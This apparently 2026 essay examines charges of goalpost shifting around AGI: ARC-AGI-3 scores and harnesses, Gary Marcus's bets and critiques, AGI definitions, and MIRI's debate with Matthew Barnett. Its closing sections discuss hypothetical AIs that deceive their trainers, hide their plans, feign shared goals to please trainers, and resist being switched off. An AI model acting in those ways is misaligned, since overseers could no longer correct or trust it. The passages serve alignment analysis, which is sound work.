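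OpenAI raised this objection after a bad result and had an obvious motive for doing so. But it named a specific cause, and others could test whether removing that cause helped. ARC Prize tested this in September with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that has the features OpenAI wanted. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. By Lakatos's standard, this was a progressive revision.

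Zeng and colleagues found something similar with their own harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the games where Opus did badly, reached 99% on the public games with no change to either model. People who took that spring's near-zero scores as proof that language models can't learn new rules were therefore reading too much into them. The scores partly reflected how badly a player does when it keeps losing track of its earlier reasoning.

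The change of harness also let enthusiasts exaggerate the improvement. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the most widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but these scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### How ARC Prize responded to the pass

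Before launching the third version, ARC Prize expected machines to still need more actions than people to learn a game, even once they could win it. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. In the same post as the scores, ARC Prize reported its prediction and said it had been wrong, and called the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

In February 2026, Chollet also predicted that models would max out the test in about a year, and said scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it. After Astra, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

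ARC Prize nevertheless denied that Astra was AGI. It had said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, and after Astra passed, it pointed out that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra did well on the games, which tested efficiency but gave little evidence that it could learn any skill. The range of tasks was already part of Chollet's definition in 2019, so ARC Prize didn't add that requirement to exclude Astra.

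A test can be fair even if a low score rules out AGI and a high score doesn't establish it. An eye exam, for example, can disqualify a would-be pilot but can't show that someone is able to fly. One could still object that this test can only count against AI, since the project's team wrote in 2025 of the gap between how people and machines learn, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", as The Decoder reports. But the two-way constraint requires only that a pass count as some evidence, and Chollet changed his forecast because of one.

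In July 2026, a reader of the blog The Algorithmic Bridge commented that even if GPT reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, "it will still be irrelevant", because companies would get there by training on masses of similar games. The reader said so before the pass and gave a reason that researchers can investigate. But if a perfect score is irrelevant, so was the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 had just got, and someone who holds this view shouldn't have taken comfort from that low score. Training on similar games may also be an incomplete explanation. Frieder's system got 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games, by testing guesses about the rules and recording in files what it had confirmed and ruled out. Practice on other games may still have helped, since one version used a model with extra training on records of agents at work.

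Gary Marcus's reaction to Astra falls in between. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result "great and impressive" but no proof of AGI, and said he suspected there would be "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. That prediction is reasonable but hard to prove wrong, since every system so far has had loads of problems. It would be more useful if he named a few such tasks and a date.

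ARC Prize could still be shifting the goalposts if it adopted a criterion that was already on record. Chollet's 2019 paper has a section on efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk. ARC Prize's post on Astra estimates that a human brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, while Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. If ARC Prize now announced that energy use was what really separated people from machines, it could truthfully say that Chollet had raised the subject seven years earlier. But he had raised several others too, and ARC Prize would be choosing the one on which machines still lose.

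### Whether test makers can always find a gap

ARC Prize builds each version of its benchmark from tasks that people find easy and current models find hard. Critics object that this guarantees low initial scores on every new version, however much models have improved since the last one.

Chollet proposed a stopping rule when he discussed o3 in December 2024. AGI will have arrived, he said, when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, the evidence that AI still falls short is that people can find such tasks, not that it scores low on a new test at first. We learn little about a system's overall ability from its scores on these tests, but we would learn a lot if people could no longer devise them.

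This is a good reply, and it suggests paying more attention to how long each gap lasts than to how wide it is at first. Successive gaps have lasted about five years, one year and five months. They shortened partly because the tests drew more money and attention, since hardly any large company was working on ARC-AGI-1 for most of its life. A better measure would be the share of puzzle ideas the designers had to discard because models could already solve them. If that share were rising towards 100%, Chollet's rule would be nearly met, and outsiders could tell in advance.

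The rule has no deadline, an objection Feyerabend also made to Lakatos. Nobody can show that a task of the right kind doesn't exist, only that people have looked for one and failed. ARC Prize could fix this by saying in advance how much searching is enough, such as a year's work by a team of a certain size.

The rule can also give the wrong answer in both directions. Machines might still fail some odd visual puzzle long after they can do nearly every job, and the rule would then withhold the name "AGI" from a system that had transformed the economy. Or the designers might run out of short puzzles too early, and the rule would grant the name too soon. The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 came in for 90-minute sessions, and a test that short can't include things ordinary people learn over months, such as how a particular office works. Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be his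 video editor is about this slower kind of learning.

The harness the rule applies to also matters. According to Faisal, by December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its maker's adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 81.2%. So the third gap has closed only if systems may use their own memory features. ARC Prize has said that a future AGI should be able to manage without them. That seems slightly unfair, since the human players could remember their reasoning between moves.

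ARC-AGI-4 will test Chollet's rule more severely. Faisal reports that it will aim at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. ARC Prize set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC-AGI-4 will follow the rule Chollet laid down in 2024 if people like them can do the new tasks fairly easily. If only unusually inventive people can, ARC Prize will have dropped the words "easy for ordinary people" just after machines met the old standard, and its critics will be right to call that goalpost shifting.

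## The charge against capability skeptics, and their charge in return

Critics probably accuse Gary Marcus of goalpost shifting more often than any other capability skeptic. We can check the accusation better than usual because he has offered many bets and published many claims with dates attached.

### The errors Marcus collected

In January 2020 Marcus posted a list of sentences that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had finished absurdly. When he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus treated these failures as evidence against the idea that a system with nothing built in can learn to understand the world just by predicting text. He thought it was time to invest in other approaches.

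That August, he and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had reviewed Hofstadter's chess forecast, did the same for the next model in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had put off their requests for access, so a colleague who had it ran the prompts for them. They sorted the errors by type of reasoning, such as biological, physical and social. In one example, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half.

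Marcus and Davis expected people to object that GPT-3 gets such questions right if you word them differently. They had seen this themselves when GPT-3 correctly answered a multiple-choice version of the juice question. They replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work.

Both articles mostly described systems that already existed, so a later model's success couldn't make those descriptions false. It could only weaken Marcus's inference that systems of this kind lacked something they would need.

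### Alexander's retest

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried fifteen of the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, he scored it between five and seven out of nine on the prompts GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half out of six on those the original GPT-3 had failed. Some of the scoring was subjective. For example, the model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and Alexander pointed out that Americans don't normally tell each other that they speak fluent English.

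Some people suspected OpenAI of correcting GPT-3's famous mistakes by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes an absurd question about Donald Trump's tweets, which GPT-3 had once answered with rambling nonsense and now answered with the same sensible sentence every time. Alexander checked for hand correction by trying similar questions and found no sign of it in Marcus's examples.

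Alexander thought the episode was part of a cycle. Someone shows that a model fails at simple tasks and says that those tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder tasks and makes the same claim about them. Alexander added that this doesn't prove Marcus wrong, because engineers could fix the faults of the ELIZA chatbot one at a time for years without making it intelligent. But if something is missing from these models, he argued, Marcus's examples don't reveal it, because newer models can do each of them within a year or two.

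Davis found a flaw in the method. Alexander had retested only prompts that the older models got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the new one had started to get wrong. Retesting only the failures can also exaggerate improvement, because these models answer partly at random. If a model gets each question right half the time and we re-ask six that it got wrong, it has about a one in three chance of getting at least four right without having improved. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the 2020 article, he found a much smaller improvement and some backsliding.

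In 2023, GPT-4 answered all fifteen questions correctly, which made luck an implausible explanation. A model with a 50% chance of getting each question right would get all fifteen about once in 33,000 attempts. The questions had been on the web for years by then, so training data may have helped somewhat, but GPT-4 also gave good answers when people varied the wording.

### What would have counted against Marcus's reply

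In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he still saw "zero qualitative change". He said the examples had only ever illustrated general problems, which remained. He also said his goalposts hadn't moved, because he and Davis had set them out in *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book they finished before they had heard of GPT-2.

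Marcus is right that the class of error matters more than the instance. A pupil who gets 7 × 8 wrong and then learns the answer is 56 may still be unable to multiply. To find out, we set new problems and count the right answers. But Marcus's classes were as broad as "physical reasoning", and he didn't say what share of new questions a model would have to get right for him to consider the problem solved.

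Marcus offered a bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Almost anyone would expect the same, since even a system that answers 99% of such questions correctly should fail about five times if two people try 500 questions in a day. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a model of the world.

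The two-way constraint is a bigger problem for Marcus. If miscounting trophies was evidence that GPT-2 had no model of the world, counting them correctly is evidence that its successor has one, unless someone can show that it used a narrower method. Marcus suggested that the newer models had only matched patterns in more text, and that OpenAI might have trained them on his examples. Both guesses were reasonable in 2022, but he couldn't test them because OpenAI kept its training data secret, and he was justifiably angry about that. Untested guesses justify giving the successes less weight, but they don't justify the claim of "zero qualitative change", which gives the successes no weight at all.

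Marcus's defenders say that he and Davis were only testing whether human language works the way GPT-3 does. A scientist testing a hypothesis can keep designing better tests and doesn't have to name a decisive one. This is a fair defense of the lists, but Marcus was also arguing about where the field should invest, and that argument depends heavily on whether the failures go away by themselves.

Marcus did better when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked him to name tasks that even "GPT-10" would do poorly with no new ideas added. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. He did name what would end the revising, but the condition that the model be "just bigger" makes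 it hard to hold him to his promise. Companies have since added training in step-by-step reasoning, tools and memory, so Marcus can truthfully say that nobody has built the system he described. Because he stated that condition in advance, this isn't goalpost shifting.

Marcus also estimated a 90% chance that AI needed a paradigm shift, and an 80% chance that it would have to include symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules and propositions of the kind ordinary programs use. Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%. Marcus accepted two bets on these questions, and both depend on how the first AGI works internally.

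Neither bet has an agreed answer yet, and the two men may well disagree about what would settle them. A commenter on *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, said that reasoning models are still language models, with a lot of extra reinforcement learning (training that rewards success). Marcus could reply that in 2022 he gave examples of what he would count as a paradigm shift, including a system that used a language model as one component, alongside a memory for storing and retrieving symbolic propositions. The software that had Claude write the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program, then check the program against events, looks at least a little like such a system.

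The title of that post makes a different accusation, that Marcus denies abilities AI already has. Being out of date in this way is a fault, but it doesn't involve changing what a milestone shows. One commenter added that Marcus will admit a mistake if people point it out without attacking him.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed to a much better test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. They listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight by the end of 2027. They took the tasks from bets Marcus had proposed earlier and dropped those that needed a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The film and novel tasks are recognizably the ones from his GPT-10 promise of 2022, so he didn't invent them to suit the models of 2024.

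If AI can do eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both promised to donate their own amount whatever happens, so the bet decides who picks the charities. At these odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if the chance of eight tasks is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. According to a note in the text, the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

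The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges will decide whether each task is feasible on a modest budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task can count even if no company has pursued it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify.

No panel has ruled yet, so the right-hand column below is only a rough judgment.

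| Task | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Probably close, with the jokes the hardest part |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no obvious inventions | Unclear, because it depends on how the judges rate the prose |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Probably close, since GPT-6 Astra beat typical players on most ARC-AGI-3 levels, but those games are small |
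| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably within reach, since software can look up every citation |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Unclear, since few human experts could do this reliably |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | No good evidence |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | No good evidence |
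| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Open to dispute, since the most famous results so far are in mathematics |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably met, given that AI produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must do all the others, including the bug-free code and the Nobel-caliber discovery. If the tasks were independent, a 91% chance of getting eight particular ones would require about a 99% chance on each. They aren't independent, since one better model could do several of them, but he still gave Marcus generous odds. Marcus could easily win this bet even if he is wrong about how fast AI is improving.

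Marcus has made riskier forecasts about the same list. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Unlike his offer about GPT-4, this prediction had a number and a date.

Marcus hasn't softened his general view. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, he told a conference in Dubai in December 2026 that AGI won't arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep comprehension. He and Davis made the same two complaints in 2020. Marcus could lose the bet and still be right about AGI, because the two bettors agreed only that the eight tasks would be "strong evidence" for generality. That wording would let him say the evidence had misled him, but he should still change his mind substantially, because he Himself called the evidence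 strong.

### Shifts or repairs

Marcus and Brundage have clarified two of the tasks, including the mathematics task, which originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its setup and discussed it with Davis, who had first framed the task. An arbitrary proof may rely on hundreds of pages of earlier work that nobody has put into a computer's library, so a system could fail because the library was incomplete. The revised task uses only proofs whose ingredients are already in such libraries or can be reached by reading a limited number of extra pages. A system must get 20 out of 20, with papers from different areas of mathematics.

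This is a repair, because it removes an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question. It also makes the task easier, which hurts Marcus's side, so it can't have been meant to protect his conclusion. The new version leaves the limit on extra pages as "N," to be filled in later, and that number should be set before the judges meet.

The obituary task is less clear-cut. It first required brief, engaging obituaries without obvious hallucinations, and the amendment requires them to match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. "Engaging" was vague, so the judges needed some standard, and a newspaper's published work is a sensible one that anyone can consult. But the amendment also makes the task harder, which helps Marcus. A model that could write a decent paragraph about a dead politician might have met the first wording but would not meet the second. The amendment appears under both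 men's names and is marked as an amendment, so readers can see what changed. It is probably also a repair. It would look much worse if they had added it after an AI had written some passable short obituaries and Brundage had claimed the point.

### LeCun's table and Bender and Koller's bear

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder claim than any of Marcus's. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text anywhere explains this. He concluded that a system trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". By 2023 OpenAI's chat models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

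LeCun had said "never", so one success was enough to refute him. His own remark might have ended up in the training data, but the models could also handle other objects on other surfaces. He wrongly assumed that a text has to explain a fact for a system to learn it. Plenty of stories convey this kind of fact without explaining it, such as when someone bumps into a table and spills the coffee.

LeCun kept his conclusion. In another interview with Fridman, in 2024, he asked why machines can't learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or to load a dishwasher like a ten-year-old, as *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records. These are good tests, because nobody can load a dishwasher by reciting text, but they test how quickly a system learns physical skills, whereas the table question tested what it knows.

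By 2026 he was arguing that language models work so well in two domains because symbol manipulation is "kind of the substrate of reasoning" there, as Gamble quotes him in *AI for the Real World*. For everyday things that need common sense or planning, he said, "they're just never going to get there." This revision is substantive because he specifies which tasks should stay hard. But he has gone back to "never" after learning that he had misjudged what models can learn from text, much as Hofstadter moved on to music after misjudging chess. His prediction would have been better with a date and a list of everyday tasks.

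The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued for a similar limit in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They held that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they understood as the connection between words and what people use them to communicate. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. One of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to fend it off with some sticks, but the octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and can't help. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question and the prompt "Three plus five equals", and it did badly on both. Within months GPT-3 was giving relevant answers.

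Bender kept her position, and in 2021 she and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string together likely words without reference to meaning. That is consistent with the 2020 paper, which based its conclusion on a definition of meaning and not on GPT-2's performance. But if good answers can't count against the conclusion, GPT-2's bad answers never supported it. Defenders can also point out that the paper was only about systems trained on form alone, while newer models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers. That restriction was in the original paper, so it is fair to use it now. But this defense doesn't apply to GPT-3, which had learned from text alone and could already say something useful about the bear.

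### The charge of lowering the bar

In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* (2025), Marcus accused the other side of redefining AGI so that they could say it had arrived or soon would. He said the term's meaning had been reasonably clear for a long time. His own definition, from May 2023, requires flexibility and generality, along with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two researchers he credits with coining the term, approved this definition.

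He objects to OpenAI defining AGI by economically valuable work, because a separate narrow program could automate each job without anything general existing. He thinks a definition based on profits is even worse, since the iPhone would have met it long ago. He also criticizes people who claim AGI has been achieved by fitting the definition to whatever current systems do. His example is an October 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, which credited the best models with competence at pretty much any information task. Models at the time still invented facts in biographies and made illegal chess moves. He also complains about people who write at length about AGI without defining it.

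The objections to the definitions are good, but the account of OpenAI gets the order of events wrong. Marcus presents the economic definition as a retreat from a better one that OpenAI used in February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that OpenAI published the economic definition in its charter in April 2018, so it predates both the 2023 wording and Marcus's own definition. OpenAI has used both definitions at once, which is confusing and lets it pick whichever suits it, but it didn't adopt the economic one to get around a milestone.

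The meaning was also less clear than Marcus says. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn of an "illusion of consensus" about the term. They list eight things researchers have meant by "generality" alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do, whether it had encountered those tasks in training, and whether its performance surprises people. They argue that when a goal is vague, researchers can easily interpret an experiment afterwards as supporting it.

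That warning applies to Marcus as well. He says that his goalposts haven't moved, and his wording hasn't. But "comparable to human intelligence" doesn't specify how reliable a system has to be, or at which tasks. He can keep the same wording for decades and still decide case by case whether each new system qualifies. The bet with Brundage is far better in this respect because it doesn't leave that decision to him.

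### How AGI left the Microsoft contract

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI gave both a financial interest in how AGI was defined. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to prefer a looser definition and Microsoft a stricter one.

Willison traces how OpenAI and Microsoft have handled the definition of AGI. Their public statements in 2019 referred to AGI without giving a test for it. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had set one: OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Scientific American asked at the time how such a panel could possibly decide.

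The question soon mattered much less. In February 2026, the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged. But in April, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, published by OpenAI, said that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

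Marcus is right that a profit test has nothing to do with cognition, but it is less clear that the test lowered the bar. As with Patel's revenue test, competition could keep a general system's earnings low, and OpenAI is still far from $100 billion in total profits. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not count toward the contract's test. The two companies replaced the target property with one that accountants could measure because they needed to know what each owed the other. This is a problem only when someone cites such a test as an answer to the older question about intelligence.

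### The claim in Nature that AI has arrived

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego said in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) that it does and that "the evidence is clear". Nature had invited the piece, and the four had been discussing the question for a year across philosophy, linguistics and computer science, according to Johnson, who wrote about it for the university. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument that current systems count as generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" once people clear up some confusions, make fair comparisons and avoid biases in favor of humans.

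The dispute over Apple's puzzles showed that it is reasonable to insist on fair comparisons. But the argument depends mostly on what counts as "reasonable standards", and people who accept fair comparisons can still disagree about which standard to use.

| Standard | First stated | Do the systems of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | 2018 | Almost certainly not |
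| Microsoft and OpenAI's contract: able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | 2023 | Apparently not |
| Marcus: as flexible, resourceful and reliable as people | 2023 | He says no, but has given no measure |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | 2024 | Too early to say |
| Chen and colleagues: core cognitive abilities comparable to a human's | 2026 | They say yes |

Some critics think the question is badly put. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that human-level intelligence is a loose collection of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. It adds that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* objects that we first have to say what intelligence in a machine would be, and then how we could tell, and accuses the four of begging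 questions.

Another objection is that it is wrong to judge both AI systems and humans only by their outputs, because people built the systems and know that they work by predicting the next token, whereas the human mind is still partly a mystery. If we can look inside the systems, we should, and Moor would agree that what we find could overturn a judgment based on outputs. But knowing that engineers trained a system to predict the next token doesn't tell us how it does so. Predicting the next token of a correct proof could take a great deal of mathematics or, if the proof is in the training data, almost none.

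To show that Chen and colleagues lowered the bar in the strict sense, a critic would need to find a higher one they had set earlier. Otherwise, it is fairer to ask them which results would change their minds, a question Marcus should have answered in 2022. People have gaps in their abilities too, so an enthusiast can excuse any single failure by pointing to a person who would also fail. Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't be his video editor is harder to excuse this way, because plenty of people of ordinary intelligence can learn that job in a few months. Chen and colleagues could say that learning a job over months isn't part of general intelligence, or that it is a part current systems lack. The first answer would make their standard considerably lower than the one most employers use for people.

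## The charge against those who warn of catastrophe

Just as capability skeptics face awkward questions when an AI does something they said it couldn't do, people who warn of catastrophe face them when an AI behaves well. If they have argued that AI is dangerous partly because some problem is hard, and a machine then seems to solve it, critics expect them to worry less. If they answer that the problem was never the important one, critics say they have moved the goalposts.

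The best-documented dispute of this kind is about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers have long argued that an AI far smarter than people would probably kill everyone. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote the essay on witch trials that explains why, if an observation would support a belief, its absence must count against that belief, so it is fair to hold him to that rule.

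### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He started from their older writings, which treated "value identification" as a hard part of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want. Solving it meant giving a computer a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones that stayed safe even when a powerful AI pursued whatever scored best. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), for example, you ask a genie to get your mother away from the middle of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. You also wanted her alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so, and nobody could list everything they would want in every case.

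Barnett then pointed out that GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions and usually does what people mean, even when their words are incomplete. He expected that programmers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and get a verdict about as reliable as an ordinary person's. They could use those verdicts to train other AIs. He concluded that value identification was turning out to be easier than MIRI had said, so its researchers should think alignment as a whole is somewhat easier too.

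He did not say that MIRI expected AIs to fail to understand human values, and he opened the post by warning readers against that interpretation. An AI could understand human values but lie about them or stay silent, and then programmers couldn't use what it knew. He considered GPT-4 a new development because it gives its judgments to anyone who asks. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that anyone had solved the rest of alignment.

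### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied in the comments on Barnett's post that the problem had always been making an AI care about human values, not making it know them. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996 thought" it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said that human values are complicated and that all of that complexity has to get into the AI's preferences. In his view, better predictions don't help with this, just as smoother ball bearings don't help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

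Barnett complained that all three had answered a claim he said he was not making. He had a point, although he admitted adding his clearest paragraph on the distinction after they replied, and a year later he regretted his careless wording.

Bensinger explained why an AI might know what humans value without caring about it. Training tends to correct false beliefs about biochemistry because they lead to mistakes in biochemistry, but an AI that doesn't value human welfare can be just as good at the subject. A commenter objected that developers decide what to reward, so they can punish bad preferences as well as false beliefs. Bensinger replied that trainers can't use rewards to distinguish an AI that shares their goal from one that wants something else and expects to get it by pleasing them. GPT-4's answers to moral questions do almost nothing to settle this disagreement, because both kinds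 of AI would give them.

He also asked what GPT-4's moral judgment was for, since a programmer could always have had the computer ask a person. It is useful mostly because a model can review millions of decisions during training, which a person can't do. A person also often lacks the context to judge those decisions, whereas a model can read whatever the AI in training can read. This gives developers a better tool for trying to make an AI care, but it doesn't show that they will succeed.

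Soares thought the hard part of specifying values had always been finding goals that would still be good if something vastly powerful pursued them, not answering everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a woman is in labor and your car has a flat tire. He also recalled predicting in late 2021 or early 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. If he remembers correctly, GPT-4 gave him little reason to change his mind in 2023. But as a commenter named Martin Randall pointed out, Barnett was asking about changes since 2007, and Soares could have changed his mind after GPT-3 came out in 2020.

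### What MIRI had written before GPT-4

The two sides quoted many of the same texts at each other, and nearly every text gives some support to both.

| Text | Support for Barnett | Support for MIRI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, 2007 | The missing ingredient is the set of judgments an ordinary person would make | A safe genie has to share your values |
| Yudkowsky's talk on why alignment is hard, 2016 | The trouble starts when programmers choose too simple a goal, making people smile | The AI realizes that its programmers would object, and hides its plans |
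| Soares's paper on value learning, 2016 | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" | A machine that understood its designers' intentions might still not act on them |
| MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 | Writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible" | Working out the intended goal isn't enough, and an AI could learn values from data |
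| Soares's talk, 2017 | Learning the right values is part of the critical work | So is connecting those values to what the AI does |
| A page on MIRI's reference site Arbital, 2017 | A function that returned human values would probably solve "the whole problem" | The function would have to work from a complete physical description of the universe |

MIRI's researchers were clearly distinguishing between knowing and caring before GPT-4 came out, since the AI in the 2016 talk understands its programmers well enough to deceive them. But they also presented specifying values as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work was "mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the result to the AI's decisions. He later wrote that he had "long said" most of the difficulty lies in pointing an AI at any goal at all. He may well have said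 so, but someone who heard only the 2017 talk could reasonably have thought that finding the right goal was about half the job.

None of these passages specifies how good an AI's moral judgment has to be before the problem counts as solved. The commenter Vaniver argued that "pretty good" isn't enough for a very powerful AI, and that MIRI had always implied a higher standard. Yudkowsky's proposed ideal was an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Another commenter replied that it is odd to illustrate such a high standard with an AI that misunderstands a request to rescue your mother. GPT-4 meets the standard suggested by the rescue story, but falls short of Yudkowsky's ideal.

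Bensinger granted that MIRI "should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment", which means getting an AI to adopt the goal its developers train it on. He also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to be this good with language so early. Barnett guesses that this is partly why they thought specifying an AI's goals would be so hard. If an AI learned to understand language only just before it became superintelligent, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make it safe. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a reader's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Other commenters pointed out that the remark allowed a few decades between the two, so it could still come true.

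Some people who share MIRI's worries agreed that views had changed. One wrote in a later review of the post that "we updated our beliefs between ~2007 and ~2023", having once thought it impossible to extract human values safely in a usable form. The reviewer thought the defensive comments came from people who had forgotten their earlier views. Randall also accepted that the problem of extracting human values now looked solvable, but counted it as about half of one of Yudkowsky's 43 listed reasons to expect disaster.

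That is about the right size of revision if the other reasons are good. Zvi Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4's common sense had to be at least somewhat reassuring, because people would have been more worried if it had lacked any. Yudkowsky himself said that if language models turned out to be at the center of AI, it would be "a small update in favor of alignment success", since they might think in sentences that people can read. He thought the rise of deep learning was a far larger update in the other direction, because its workings are hard to understand.

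The charge of goalpost shifting therefore fails in its strict sense. Nobody at MIRI had said in advance that an AI with sound moral judgment would show that alignment is easy, though MIRI's stories gave many readers that impression. They also did not repeat Marcus's mistake of seeing "zero qualitative change" in newer models. They admitted that GPT-4's skill with language had surprised them, and denied only that it was a major reason for optimism about alignment.

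### The cauldron and the word "AGI"

Soares's 2017 talk also used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. A machine whose only goal is a full cauldron might keep pouring to be extra sure it is full, and might stop anyone from switching it off. In the comments on Barnett's post, a reader called dsj said MIRI really had claimed that nobody knew how to get a general AI to do simple everyday tasks, of the kind GPT-4 now does, without the AI wanting to take over the world.

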